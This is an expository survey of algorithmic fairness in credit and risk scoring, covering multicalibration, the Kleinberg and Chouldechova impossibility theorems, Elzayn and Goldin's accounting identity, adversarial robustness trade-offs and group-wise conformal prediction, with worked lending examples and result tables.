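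Multigroup robustness follows from multiaccuracy, which requires each group's average score to match its average outcome. Multicalibration implies multiaccuracy. If a model's average score for a group must match the repayment rate in that group's records, records from outside the group can't change that average. When the attacker can change only the distribution the records come from, any multiaccurate learner is multigroup robust. An attacker who edits individual records after seeing them is harder to resist, because the usual proofs assume a random sample. Hu, Peale and Shen modify the standard algorithms to handle this case, and also prove that every useful multigroup robust algorithm must be multiaccurate.

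In experiments with census data on income, several standard models failed under simple attacks that changed labels or added records. Correcting the models afterwards with the new method protected the groups without lowering accuracy. Training a separate model for each group would be a simpler defence, but it becomes inefficient with many overlapping groups, and each model would learn only from its own group's records.

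The guarantee covers only averages. If the attacker relabels 50 members of a group from "defaulted" to "repaid" and another 50 from "repaid" to "defaulted", the number of positive labels stays the same and the bound reduces to $\varepsilon$. This protects the group's average score, but the scores of individual members may still change greatly.

### SPECTRE: protecting groups without knowing who belongs to them

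Multicalibration needs features that identify the relevant subpopulations, but some lenders may not record ethnicity or may be forbidden to use it. *Safe Fairness Guarantees Without Demographics in Classification* (Barrainkua, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) presents SPECTRE, a method meant to protect groups without this information. SPECTRE is designed to achieve high accuracy in the group where accuracy is lowest, rather than calibration, but like multicalibration it prepares for many possible populations at once.

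SPECTRE is a minimax method, which chooses the classifier with the lowest worst-case error across a set of possible populations. If the set includes populations with more of the people whom the classifier gets wrong, who often belong to minorities, errors on those people count for more in training. The choice of set is critical. Earlier methods mostly gave difficult training examples extra weight without limiting it, so a few outliers could dominate the result.

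To limit the set, SPECTRE first turns each person's features $x$ into several hundred waves, $\cos(\omega\cdot x)$ and $\sin(\omega\cdot x)$, with random directions and frequencies $\omega$. These random Fourier features describe the data at different scales, since a slow wave captures a broad trend and a fast wave captures fine detail or noise. Combining the waves with the labels gives a long list of features $\Phi(x,y)$. The set then contains every population $p$ with

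$$\bigl|\mathbb E_p[\Phi]-\mathbb E_{\text{train}}[\Phi]\bigr|\le\lambda$$

for each feature. One setting controls the typical frequency and another the width $\lambda$, and neither requires group labels to choose. On artificial data with a 10% minority, low frequencies gave a boundary that suited the majority, and very high ones gave a boundary that followed noise.

Barrainkua and colleagues tested SPECTRE on US census data from 20 states, predicting whether people were employed and whether they earned more than $50,000. They defined groups by race, and then by race and gender together. Across the states, SPECTRE had the highest average accuracy in the worst-off group and the least variation, even compared with methods that used group labels during training. The table gives the results by race for seven states. Each cell contains overall accuracy, then accuracy in the worst-off group, in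 percent. XGBoost is a popular method based on decision trees, and GDRO is a minimax method that uses group labels. The SPECTRE results are for the version tuned for overall accuracy.

| State and task | People in smallest group | XGBoost | GDRO | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana, employment | 1 | 77.5; 46.6 | 73.7; 21.0 | 76.0; 66.1 |
| Rhode Island, income | 1 | 79.2; 59.1 | 78.5; 59.4 | 76.8; 73.3 |
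| Vermont, income | 2 | 77.7; 41.9 | 75.6; 66.4 | 75.8; 67.1 |
| Montana, income | 3 | 77.8; 15.2 | 75.9; 53.4 | 72.9; 62.5 |
| Connecticut, employment | 8 | 79.3; 58.0 | 74.2; 54.1 | 77.5; 62.7 |
| Michigan, employment | 21 | 79.5; 65.6 | 74.0; 49.1 | 77.8; 64.5 |
| Oregon, employment | 21 | 78.9; 63.2 | 74.3; 58.0 | 77.5; 69.9 |

In states where the smallest group had at most three people, SPECTRE beat XGBoost in the worst-off group by 14 to 47 points. In the other three states, it ranged from 1 point worse to 7 points better. When a group has three members, one person's result changes its accuracy by 33 points, so a few people may account for much of the advantage. Barrainkua and colleagues report a loss in overall accuracy of 1% to 4%, but in Montana it was almost 5 points.

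On the Compas data on reoffending, SPECTRE did no better than logistic regression in the worst-off racial group. Barrainkua and colleagues explain that their type of classifier performed poorly on most of the racial groups even when they trained it on each group alone, and that a minimax method can't protect a group whose outcomes it can't predict. On German credit data, with groups defined by gender and marital status, SPECTRE was 62.9% accurate in the worst-off group, compared with 55.1% for XGBoost, but its demographic parity gap was larger, at 22.6 points compared with 13.0.

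SPECTRE also gives upper limits on each group's error, but computing them requires group labels for part of the data. Each limit is computed by reweighting the training examples to make the group's error as high as possible while keeping the average of every feature within $\lambda$. Barrainkua and colleagues conclude that the group's true error can't exceed this maximum if the true population is in the set. But the set also contains populations with people unlike anyone in the sample, which the calculation leaves out, so the true maximum may be higher than the computed one. The limits are also looser for minorities, because the feature averages are taken over the whole population, where small changes in the majority can offset large ones in a minority.

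### One altered form, and unequal approval rates

These guarantees all concern averages over people, and none provides a certified radius. The lender's final scores are perfectly calibrated for both groups and for the self-employed, but a member of group $a$ can gain 25 points by changing one answer from "self-employed" to "employee".

The corrections can invalidate a certificate that a model already has. In the earlier example of a network with a Lipschitz constant of 3, an applicant had a score of 0.646 and a certified radius of 0.2. Suppose the algorithm finds that people with incomes below $30,000 and scores between 0.6 and 0.7 repay less often than predicted, and lowers their scores by 0.15. If this applicant earns $29,999, the score drops to 0.496 and the lender refuses the loan. If the applicant earned one dollar more, the score would still be 0.646. Noarov and Roth divide rare forms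 into cells and use a separate coin toss for each cell, so their fixed scores can also differ greatly between two almost identical applicants in neighbouring cells.

Multicalibration is a stricter form of group calibration, which usually conflicts with the fairness criteria of parity and equalized odds when base rates differ. If the lender approves everyone with a final score above 0.5, the 60 employees in group $a$ get loans and nobody in group $b$ does. Of those who would repay, the lender approves 70% in group $a$ and none in group $b$.

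Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend this kind of outcome with an example from weather forecasting. Suppose it rains on 80% of days in one city and 20% in another, and a forecaster working a year ahead can't predict anything more specific. Forecasts of 80% and 20% are then as good as possible, but on days that turn out sunny, the forecast chance of rain will have been much higher in the first city than in the second. They accept that the argument has limits when applied to people, and that preferential treatment may be right for a group that earns less because of past discrimination, since accurate scores will reproduce the effects of that discrimination.

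## The case that the three aims conflict

The multicalibrated lender gave every applicant an accurate score and still refused everyone in group $b$. A better algorithm couldn't have avoided this kind of result, because when base rates differ, group calibration and equal average scores for people with the same outcome can't both hold. The case that robustness conflicts with the other aims is weaker, because it relies on particular models and experiments rather than a general theorem.

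### Why group calibration excludes equal error rates

The main theorems grew out of a dispute over Compas, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In 2016, reporters at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Compas had rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved that this kind of conflict is almost always unavoidable.

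Suppose that half of a lender's applicants in group $a$ would repay, but only a fifth of those in group $b$, so the base rates are 0.5 and 0.2. Besides group calibration, Kleinberg and colleagues require that people who would repay have the same average score $y$ in both groups, and that people who would default have the same average score $x$ in both. These conditions are the counterpart of equalized odds for scores. Group calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate, because at every score the share who repay equals the score. Therefore

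$$0.5x+0.5y=0.5,\qquad 0.8x+0.2y=0.2 .$$

The first equation gives $x+y=1$ and the second gives $4x+y=1$. Subtracting the first from the second gives $3x=0$, so $x=0$ and $y=1$. Everyone who would default must therefore score 0 and everyone who would repay must score 1, which requires perfect prediction.

The only other exception is equal base rates. The two equations are then identical and have many solutions, including one constant score for everybody. The theorem applies to scores produced by any method, including human judgment. Group calibration fixes the average scores at 0.5 and 0.2, which directly rules out equal averages across whole groups, a version of demographic parity. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if a score nearly meets all three conditions, either the score is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. They do not quantify "nearly" in their statement of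 the theorem.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived a similar result for yes-or-no decisions. Let $p$ be a group's base rate, and let precision be the share of positive decisions that turn out to be correct. Then

$$\text{false positive rate}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}\cdot\text{true positive rate}.$$

The first factor is 1 for group $a$ and 0.25 for group $b$. If precision and the true positive rate are both 80% in each group, the false positive rate is 20% in group $a$ and 5% in group $b$. Other shared values of precision and the true positive rate would give the same fourfold ratio. In the Compas data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal precision and equal true positive rates, the false positive rate would therefore have been 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white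 defendants. The actual ratio was larger, mostly because Compas also had a higher true positive rate for black defendants.

Chouldechova also calculated how such a gap could affect prison sentences. If the false positive rate were 20% for one group of defendants and 5% for another, and a high-risk rating added a year to a sentence, defendants in the first group who would not reoffend would serve about eight weeks longer on average than those in the second.

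*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) notes an exception to Chouldechova's result for algorithms that make no false positives. A lender that never approves a defaulter has a false positive rate of zero in both groups and can also equalize the true positive rates. But if it approves 80% of those who would repay in each group, 17% of the people it refuses in group $a$ would have repaid, compared with 5% in group $b$.

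Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of "fairness"*, adds another criterion, the number of positive predictions divided by the number of actual positives. Compas rated more black defendants high-risk than reoffended (58.8% against 51.4%), but fewer white defendants than reoffended (34.8% against 39.3%). Miconi shows that any fallible and non-trivial predictor that equalizes one of three criteria across groups (this ratio, the error rates or the reliability of predictions) cannot fully equalize the others. Parts of each criterion can still be equalized together. For example, the ratio equals the true positive rate divided by precision, so a lender can equalize all three quantities if it accepts unequal false positive rates.

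### The least sensitivity that group calibration allows

Two standard facts connect these theorems to the Lipschitz constant. Group calibration makes the gap between the groups' mean scores equal to the gap between their base rates, which is 0.3 here. And the gap in mean scores can't exceed the score's Lipschitz constant times the Wasserstein distance between the groups. If that distance is 0.4, as in the earlier example, the score's constant must be at least $0.3/0.4=0.75$. Because of the sigmoid, the logit's constant $L$ must be at least four times that, or 3. In general,

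$$L\;\ge\;\frac{4\,|p_a-p_b|}{W},$$

where $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the base rates and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance.

If the lender lowers $L$ to 1, the gap in mean scores is at most $0.25\times0.4=0.1$, which is closer to parity, and an attacker can move any score only a third as far as the old limit allowed. But the base rates are still 0.3 apart, so the errors in the two groups' mean scores add up to at least 0.2, and at least one group's mean score is wrong by 0.1 or more. More data or a better optimizer can't change this. Low sensitivity therefore favours robustness and parity at the expense of group calibration.

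The lender could avoid the conflict with robustness by training the network with $L=1$ and then multiplying all its logits by 3. The certified radius of every decision at a threshold of 0.5 would stay the same, and $L$ would again be high enough for group calibration. Group calibration therefore rules out a tight limit on how far scores can move, but still allows large certified radii. The conflict with parity of mean scores can't be avoided in this way, because group calibration requires the gap between the groups' mean scores that parity forbids.

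The minimum also depends on how different the groups' applications are. If the Wasserstein distance were 2 instead of 0.4, the minimum would be 0.6, and a network with $L=1$ could meet it. Even then, the network might be miscalibrated for other reasons.

### How accuracy limits the total

The impossibility theorems cover perfect fairness, which few people expect. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, calculate how large the violations have to be. They assume that the score is calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily within each group, and they measure two kinds of unfairness:

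- Miscalibration, $\delta_C$, compares people with the same score and takes the difference between the groups' repayment rates.
- Imbalance, $\delta_B$, compares people with the same outcome and takes the difference between the groups' average scores.

Each is a weighted sum over scores or outcomes, with more weight where people are numerous and both groups are well represented. For a yes-or-no outcome $Y$ and group membership $G$, Elzayn and Goldin prove that

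$$\delta_B+\delta_C=\text{MSE}\times\bigl[P(G=a\mid Y=1)-P(G=a\mid Y=0)\bigr],$$

where MSE is the score's mean squared error. They call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget.

In the lender's case, with groups of equal size, group $a$ makes up 71% of the people who would repay and 38% of those who would default, so the factor in brackets is 0.33. The lender can't change this factor but can change the mean squared error, as three possible scores illustrate.

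| Score | Mean squared error | Miscalibration | Imbalance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 for everyone | 0.228 | 0.075 | 0 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 for group $a$, 0.2 for group $b$ | 0.205 | 0 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| Perfect prediction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This identity implies the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues. If miscalibration and imbalance are both zero, either the mean squared error is zero or the two groups have the same base rate. When neither condition holds, the identity also gives the total of miscalibration and imbalance. For a score with a mean squared error of 0.1, that total would be 0.033.

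Demographic parity isn't part of the identity, but a step in the proof covers it. For two groups of equal size, that step amounts to

$$\text{gap in mean scores}+4\,\delta_C=\text{gap in base rates}.$$

With $L=1$, the lender's gap in mean scores is at most 0.1, so miscalibration must be at least 0.05. Any reduction in this gap produces a proportional increase in miscalibration if the score stays calibrated overall.

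Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness complement each other. In their view, an intervention that leaves accuracy unchanged can only exchange one kind of unfairness for another, and one that lowers accuracy increases total unfairness. This is true of the net total, in which violations in opposite directions cancel. A score with a miscalibration of 0.10 and an imbalance of $-0.03$ has the same total as one with 0.05 and 0.02, but the second is fairer on both measures. Elzayn and Goldin acknowledge that the terms can offset each other and say that this doesn't make the offsets ethically acceptable. Because of this offsetting, a fairness tool could also, in principle, reduce both violations without lowering accuracy.

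They tested what fairness tools do in practice on four datasets: Compas, Adult, German credit records and a Portuguese bank's marketing data. First they trained four kinds of model on increasing numbers of features and recalibrated each for the whole population. The measured total stayed close to the predicted value and shrank as the models became more accurate. Since the identity is a theorem, this mainly confirms that finite samples give good estimates.

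The more informative test used nine methods from two widely used toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. Some reweight the training data, others constrain the training, and others adjust the finished predictions. Methods that reduced either miscalibration or imbalance tended to increase the other and to lower accuracy, which raised the total. Elzayn and Goldin then trained logistic regressions with a penalty on imbalance. Strengthening the penalty reduced imbalance but increased miscalibration and the total. When they penalized imbalance only among people with a positive outcome, imbalance among the others also fell on some datasets, but on Compas it grew until it had reversed direction.

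The identity covers two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, and it requires overall calibration, which distribution shift can destroy. For other kinds of outcome, the conflict can disappear. Suppose a lender predicts the share of a loan each borrower will repay, and the shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The lender can tell only whether a borrower will repay more or less than half, and gives scores of 0.75 and 0.25. Group $a$ makes up 90% of borrowers in the upper half and 10% in the lower half, but within each half, both groups repay the same share on average. The score is then calibrated for both groups, and borrowers who repay the same share get the same score regardless of group. Yet the score is imperfect, and the groups' average repayments differ, at 70% and 30%.

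Elzayn and Goldin also identify conditions under which the impossibility holds again. One group must become steadily more common as the outcome rises, and the average score must never change faster than the outcome. The second is another Lipschitz condition, with a constant of 1. The example violates it because the score jumps from 0.25 to 0.75 at the midpoint.

### Robust classifiers and the rarer class

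None of these theorems involves an attacker. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, prove that robustness can widen the accuracy gap between label classes, but only for simple data. There are two classes, which follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with different centres and the same spread, and one class is $R$ times as common as the other. The analysis assumes unlimited data and compares the linear classifier that makes the fewest errors on ordinary inputs with the one that makes the fewest errors under attack. It measures both on ordinary inputs.

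The robust classifier gives less weight to features that an attacker can easily override, which usually lowers its accuracy on both classes. It also moves its boundary towards the rarer class, which increases that class's errors relative to the common one. Hu, Wu and colleagues prove that the accuracy gap between the classes is larger for the robust classifier whenever $R>1$. The extra gap grows with $R$ as long as the error on the rarer class is at most 50%.

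In their worked example, each input has 52 features, each with a standard deviation of 1. Four strong features average 1 in the rarer class and $-1$ in the common one. The other 48 are weak, with averages of 0.5 and $-0.5$. The common class is 7.4 times as frequent, and an attacker can shift every feature by 0.75. The ordinary classifier uses all 52 features and gets less than 0.1% of each class wrong. The robust classifier ignores the weak features because an attacker can push their averages past zero. If the classes were equally common, ignoring these features would raise the error to 2.3% in both. The attacker can also reduce the strong features' averages from 1 to 0.25, which leaves so little reliable evidence that the robust classifier relies heavily on how common each class is. It gets half of the rarer class wrong, while its error on the common class stays below 0.1%.

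The example is extreme. By the same formulas, the ordinary classifier is wrong on about 85% of attacked inputs and the robust one on 11.7%, while always predicting the common class would be wrong on 11.9%. The most robust linear classifier for these data is barely better than always predicting the common class, and it likewise favours that class at the expense of the rarer one. A weaker attack would leave more usable evidence and cause a smaller gap.

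The result also depends on how the data are distributed. Hu, Wu and colleagues extend the analysis to distributions with more extreme values than the Gaussian. Robustness still lowers accuracy on balanced classes, but imbalance affects the gap differently. In some special cases, however, the robust classifier weights the features exactly as the ordinary one does, and with balanced classes it then loses no accuracy. Their experiments suggest that the findings may extend to nonlinear models and real data.

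The theorem is about class fairness, so it has only indirect consequences for groups of people. If a robust lending model rejected half of the applicants who would repay, in both groups alike, the true positive rates would be equal. But these errors would affect 25% of applicants in group $a$ and 10% in group $b$, because a larger share of group $a$ would repay. The group with a larger share of its members in the rarer class would have lower accuracy even if equalized odds held.

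### A parity limit inside robust training

Rivas and Frank limited the gap between a model's average scores for men and women during adversarial training. They used 45,222 records from the Adult dataset to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. The attacker could change six numerical features, such as age and weekly working hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations, but not categories such as occupation. They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network with three random seeds and five limits on the gap.

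The table gives the average results under the strongest attack. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on high and low earners. The parity gap is the share of men predicted to be high earners minus the same share for women. The last figure in each cell is the men's true positive rate minus the women's.

| Training | Logistic regression: balanced accuracy; parity gap; true positive gap | Neural network: balanced accuracy; parity gap; true positive gap |
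|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.12; 23.85; 13.98 | 62.75; 24.22; 6.42 |
| Adversarial, no limit | 71.88; 19.18; 16.06 | 74.20; 18.89; 9.87 |
| Adversarial, limit of 15.8 points | 70.67; 15.37; 9.76 | 73.07; 14.81; 1.75 |
| Adversarial, limit of 12.2 points | 67.30; 9.17; −2.74 | 71.09; 9.59; −9.79 |
| Adversarial, limit of 7.1 points | 58.98; 0.25; −19.87 | 66.95; 2.91; −22.50 |

Robustness and parity are compatible over part of this range. With the 12.2-point limit, both models have about half the parity gap they have under unrestricted adversarial training, and are still more accurate under attack than ordinarily trained models. The tightest limit nearly eliminates the logistic regression's parity gap, but makes the model less accurate under attack than ordinary training does. Adversarial training without a limit hardly affects parity on unaltered data, where the logistic regression's gap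 falls only from 18.95 to 18.48 points.

Tighter limits also reverse the gap in true positive rates, so the models go from missing more high-earning women to missing more high-earning men. Rivas and Frank explain the reversal by dividing the parity gap into three parts:

$$\text{parity gap}=p_a\,(\text{TPR}_a-\text{TPR}_b)+(1-p_a)(\text{FPR}_a-\text{FPR}_b)+(p_a-p_b)(\text{TPR}_b-\text{FPR}_b),$$

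where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Take the lender's base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups. Equalized odds holds, and the parity gap is $0.3\times0.6=0.18$. If the lender closes this gap without changing anything in group $b$ or any false positive rate, the true positive rate in group $a$ has to drop from 80% to 44%.

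Most of the improvement in parity likewise came from lowering the higher group's rate. On unaltered data, the 12.2-point limit reduced the share of men predicted to be high earners by the logistic regression by 8.39 points, and raised the share of women by only 0.95 points. The true positive rate fell by 15.75 points for men and rose by 4.54 points for women. Together these changes exceeded the original gap of 17.32 points, so women ended with the higher true positive rate.

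The reversal doesn't occur at one reliable limit. Across seeds, models and attack strengths, 18 of the 24 series crossed zero, and near the crossing the results varied between seeds by more than their distance from zero. The training attack was also weaker than the test attack because it could shift a feature by at most 0.1 standard deviations.

The experiment doesn't include a parity limit in ordinary training, so its results can't separate the accuracy lost to parity alone from the accuracy lost to combining parity with robustness. The clearest conflict in these results is between two fairness criteria. Rivas and Frank did not measure calibration.

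### Incompatible demands for stability

In a 2026 position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution*, Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues offer a common explanation for such trade-offs. They describe each aim as a demand that a model's behaviour stay the same, or invariant, under some kind of change. For fairness, it must stay the same when a protected attribute such as age changes; for robustness, when the environment changes; and for privacy, when one person's record enters or leaves the training data. Explainability requires a model to ignore irrelevant changes and respond predictably to relevant ones. Accuracy, however, favours sensitivity to anything that helps prediction, including features that the other aims require the model to ignore.

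Binkyte and colleagues argue that the conflicts become severe when developers impose these demands on every statistical relationship. They propose using a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which others, so that a model can ignore some influences and keep the rest. In their simulation of hospital readmissions, age affects laboratory results, which are a legitimate medical reason for a higher risk score. Age also affects the type of insurance, which they treat as an unfair proxy. Each hospital's recording habits leave traces in the data that predict readmission at that hospital but not at others.

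A standard fairness penalty weakened both the legitimate and the unfair influence of age, and accuracy fell substantially. A model that used the graph to drop the unwanted variables scored best on fairness, privacy and explainability. Another model, which used partial causal knowledge and data from several hospitals, did better still at an unfamiliar hospital.

The simulation illustrates the argument but is weak evidence for it. Binkyte and colleagues built one artificial population to make the conflicts clear and measured fairness as low sensitivity to insurance type, so a model that drops insurance type is bound to do well. Real developers seldom know the full graph, and a wrong graph could lead them to remove the wrong influences. Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge these limits and that some conflicts reflect disagreements about values. They consider robustness to new hospitals, not to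 deliberate attacks.

They don't treat calibration as a separate aim, but it fits their framework. Group calibration requires scores to respond to differences in repayment rates. Parity rules out that response when the rates differ between groups, and a strict limit on $L$ rules it out when the groups' applications are similar. A causal graph could help a lender decide which requirement to give up, but it couldn't make them all compatible, because the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues applies however the lender chooses the scores.

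Cresswell's review collects evidence of conflicts between five aims: fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty quantification. For each of the ten pairs, it finds examples showing that pursuing either aim can harm the other. For example, some fairness interventions bring training examples closer to the decision boundary, where smaller perturbations can change their labels.

For uncertainty, Cresswell considers conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible labels, instead of calibrated confidence. Equalizing coverage, or how often the sets contain the true label, across groups tends to make the sets larger, as does adversarial training, and larger sets are less helpful to the people who use them. If a group already has larger sets because the model is less accurate for it, equalizing coverage can enlarge them further and make human decisions about that group even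 less accurate.

Cresswell deliberately looked for harmful interactions and mentions that helpful ones exist, including fairness interventions that also support robustness. The review therefore shows that conflicts are widespread, but not how often they occur or how large they are. Cresswell doesn't claim that the aims can't be combined, and recommends that developers rank them for each application and test all of them after every change.

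### How much slack the aims need

The main reply to the impossibility theorems is that nobody needs exact equality. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) examines which combinations of error rates become possible if the groups may differ by up to 2, 5 or 10 percentage points.

For false positive rates, false negative rates and accuracy, the answer is a formula. If each may differ by up to $\gamma$ and the base rates differ by $d$, the share of all combinations of false positive and false negative rates that qualify is

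$$\frac{4\gamma}{d}-\frac{4\gamma^2}{d^2}.$$

For the lender's gap of 0.3, this is 25% with a slack of 2 points, 56% with 5 points and 89% with 10 points.

These shares are less encouraging than they look because they include useless classifiers, such as a coin toss, which qualifies because its error rates are 50% in both groups. Equal accuracy is also much easier to combine with equal error rates than group calibration is. If a classifier's false positive and false negative rates are both 20% in every group, it is 80% accurate in every group, whatever the base rates, so it needs no slack.

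Replacing accuracy with precision brings the problem closer to calibration. Bell and colleagues found no simple formula for this version and counted solutions by computer. Across all pairs of base rates, they found 3,640 solutions with no slack, all for groups with equal base rates, and 199,314 with a slack of 10 points. With a slack of 5 points, there were many solutions when the base rates were less than 20 points apart, and more when precision was high. The number also depended on the base rates themselves, so that rates of 40% and 50%, for example, allowed more solutions than 10% and 20%.

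The lender's task is harder because its base rates are 30 points apart. By Chouldechova's identity, approving about 80% of the people who would repay requires a precision of roughly 90% with a slack of 5 points on each measure, or about 80% with a slack of 10 points.

Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets for groups of people whom a model could select while keeping all three measures nearly equal. They required 30% of the people selected to be false positives. The table shows some of their results.

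| Task and groups | Base rates | Shares of people selected for which a solution existed |
|---|---|---|
| Employment in New York, by sex | 44.3%, 48.7% | All |
| Mathematics exam in Ukraine, rural and urban | 39.9%, 28.1% | 5–90% |
| Ukrainian exam, rural and urban | 10.4%, 6.3% | 5–20% |
| Diabetes risk in Bangladesh, by sex | 90.1%, 44.8% | 5–10% |
| Ukrainian exam, by sex | 4.3%, 10.7% | None |
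| German exam in Ukraine, rural and urban | 27.0%, 8.6% | None |

The search had access to the true outcomes, so it showed that a suitable selection existed, but not that a model could find it from people's features. Bell and colleagues reason that some function could always pick the right people, if only by their position in the dataset, but a lender can't use that function on new applicants. They also show that combining attributes, such as race and sex, never reduces the largest difference in base rates and usually increases it, which leaves fewer solutions.

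A slack in percentage points can also hide large relative differences. In the diabetes data, selecting 5% of people, 30% of whom are false positives, identifies fewer than 6% of those at risk. Error measures that depend on being selected are all small in that case, so they can hardly differ by many points. If a lender has 70% precision and a 10% true positive rate in both groups, its false positive rates are 4.3% and 1.1%. These are within 5 points of each other, but the first is four times the second, a larger ratio than the nearly twofold one in the complaint about Compas.

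Elzayn and Goldin's later tests support part of the reply. Their mathematical identity explains why accurate models need less slack, since the total to be divided shrinks with the mean squared error. But the fairness tools they tried mostly moved unfairness around or increased it, so standard tools may not find a nearly fair model even when one exists. Neither set of tests involved an attacker.

Applying the criteria at different stages can also ease the conflict. Elzayn and Goldin cite Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), who combined a score calibrated for each group with decisions that have equal error rates. For example, a lender might keep the calibrated score but use a different approval threshold for each group. Chouldechova's identity still applies to the approvals, however. If the lender achieved a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, 80% of approved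 borrowers in group $a$ would repay, compared with 50% in group $b$.

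## The case for three separate guarantees combined afterwards

A lender that applies one criterion to its scores and another to its approvals already treats the aims as separate problems. In the modular approach, the guarantees are also proved separately. A developer trains the model for accuracy or robustness by whatever method works best, computes a robustness certificate from the finished model, and then uses held-out data to add statistical guarantees, for each group if necessary. This avoids the need for a single training objective that serves every aim. The main statistical tool is conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels instead of a single one.

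### Split conformal prediction

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most common version, split conformal prediction. Suppose a lender wants sets that contain the true outcome 80% of the time, so the permitted error rate $\alpha$ is 0.2. It has kept $n=9$ past applicants from group $a$ out of the training data.

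1. For each of them, compute a conformal score: 1 minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
2. Sort the scores: 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.60, 0.70.
3. Take the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, which is 8. The threshold is therefore 0.60.
4. For a new applicant, output every label whose conformal score would be at most 0.60, which means every label with a probability of at least 40%.

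An applicant with a 78% probability of repaying gets the set {repay}. One with a probability of 55% gets {repay, default}.

If the new applicant comes from the same population as the other nine, their conformal score is equally likely to take any of the ten positions in the combined ranking. It is among the lowest eight with probability 8/10, and in those cases the set contains the true label. The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that the ten people could equally well have arrived in any other order. It requires nothing of the model. Even if the scores were random noise, the guarantee

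$$P\bigl(Y\in C(X)\bigr)\ge 1-\alpha$$

would hold for the set $C(X)$, although the sets would be useless.

This probability, known as coverage, is an average over the population. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of sets that always contain the true label for 90% of people and never do for the other 10%. Coverage is then 90%, so the guarantee holds. *With Malice Towards None* (2019) proposed a stricter standard, equalized coverage, which requires coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ within each protected group. The lender can achieve it by running the procedure separately for each group.

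Suppose nine applicants from group $b$ have conformal scores of 0.22, 0.35, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.90. A shared threshold for all 18 people would be 0.75, which covers all nine in group $a$ but only seven in group $b$. If each group has its own threshold, group $b$'s is 0.80, so its sets include every label with a probability of at least 20%. An applicant from group $b$ with a 78% probability of repaying then gets {repay, default}, while one from group $a$ with the same probability gets {repay}. If the lender approves only people whose set is {repay}, equal coverage leads it to approve the applicant from group $a$ but not the one from group $b$.

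### Coverage and calibrated probabilities

Coverage is the average rate at which prediction sets contain the true label, whereas calibration requires confidence to match accuracy at every confidence level. Suppose half of a lender's sets contain both labels, and so are always right, and the other half contain one label and are right 80% of the time. Coverage is 90%, but anyone who treats one-label sets such as {repay} as 90% certain will be wrong twice as often as they expect. Conformal prediction also leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so the lender needs a separate step, such as temperature scaling or multicalibration, to correct them.

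Coverage has one major advantage over the criteria in the impossibility theorems, because every group can have 90% coverage at once, whatever the base rates. But a 2026 proof by Gao and colleagues shows that groups can't in general have both equal coverage and prediction sets of the same size.

### Separate thresholds compared with better training

Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, tested whether reliable sets depend more on training or on the thresholds. They used Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbird and landbird images, and CelebA, a dataset of celebrities' faces that the model sorts by whether the hair is blond. They arranged the data so that a misleading attribute agreed with the label 95% of the time. This attribute was the background (water or land) in Waterbirds and annotators' judgement of gender in CelebA. Each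 combination of label and attribute formed a group, giving four groups per dataset.

They took four pretrained networks and retrained only the last layer, using ordinary training or one of four "group-robust" methods. These methods aim to raise accuracy in the worst group, for example by using equal numbers of images from each group, and are unrelated to attacks. The table shows the percentage coverage in the worst-covered group, against a target of 90%, for the six settings in which ordinary training met the study's minimum accuracy. The last two columns give the difference between the best and worst training methods, in points.

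| Dataset and network | Ordinary training, shared threshold | Ordinary training, separate thresholds | Range across methods, shared | Range across methods, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 56.4 | 87.0 | 29.0 | 0.8 |
| Waterbirds, CLIP | 50.9 | 85.4 | 35.8 | 2.4 |
| Waterbirds, DINOv2 | 81.8 | 88.1 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 | 64.7 | 86.5 | 21.7 | 0.7 |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 82.1 | 88.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |
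| CelebA, CLIP | 82.2 | 88.6 | 5.9 | 0.3 |

With CLIP, the shared threshold covered 89% of all Waterbirds images but only 51% of waterbirds on land. This group made up 2.5% of the calibration data (the held-out images used to set the threshold), so its high conformal scores barely affected the threshold. Retraining the whole ResNet-50 in three ways produced the same pattern on Waterbirds, with a range of 24.9 points under a shared threshold and 0.4 points under separate ones.

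The paper's title somewhat overstates this result. In a separate comparison with more training runs, the best training method for each setting reached 85% to 89% with a shared threshold, within two points of what the ordinary model achieved with separate thresholds. The advantage of separate thresholds is that they work with any training method, so a developer doesn't have to find the best one.

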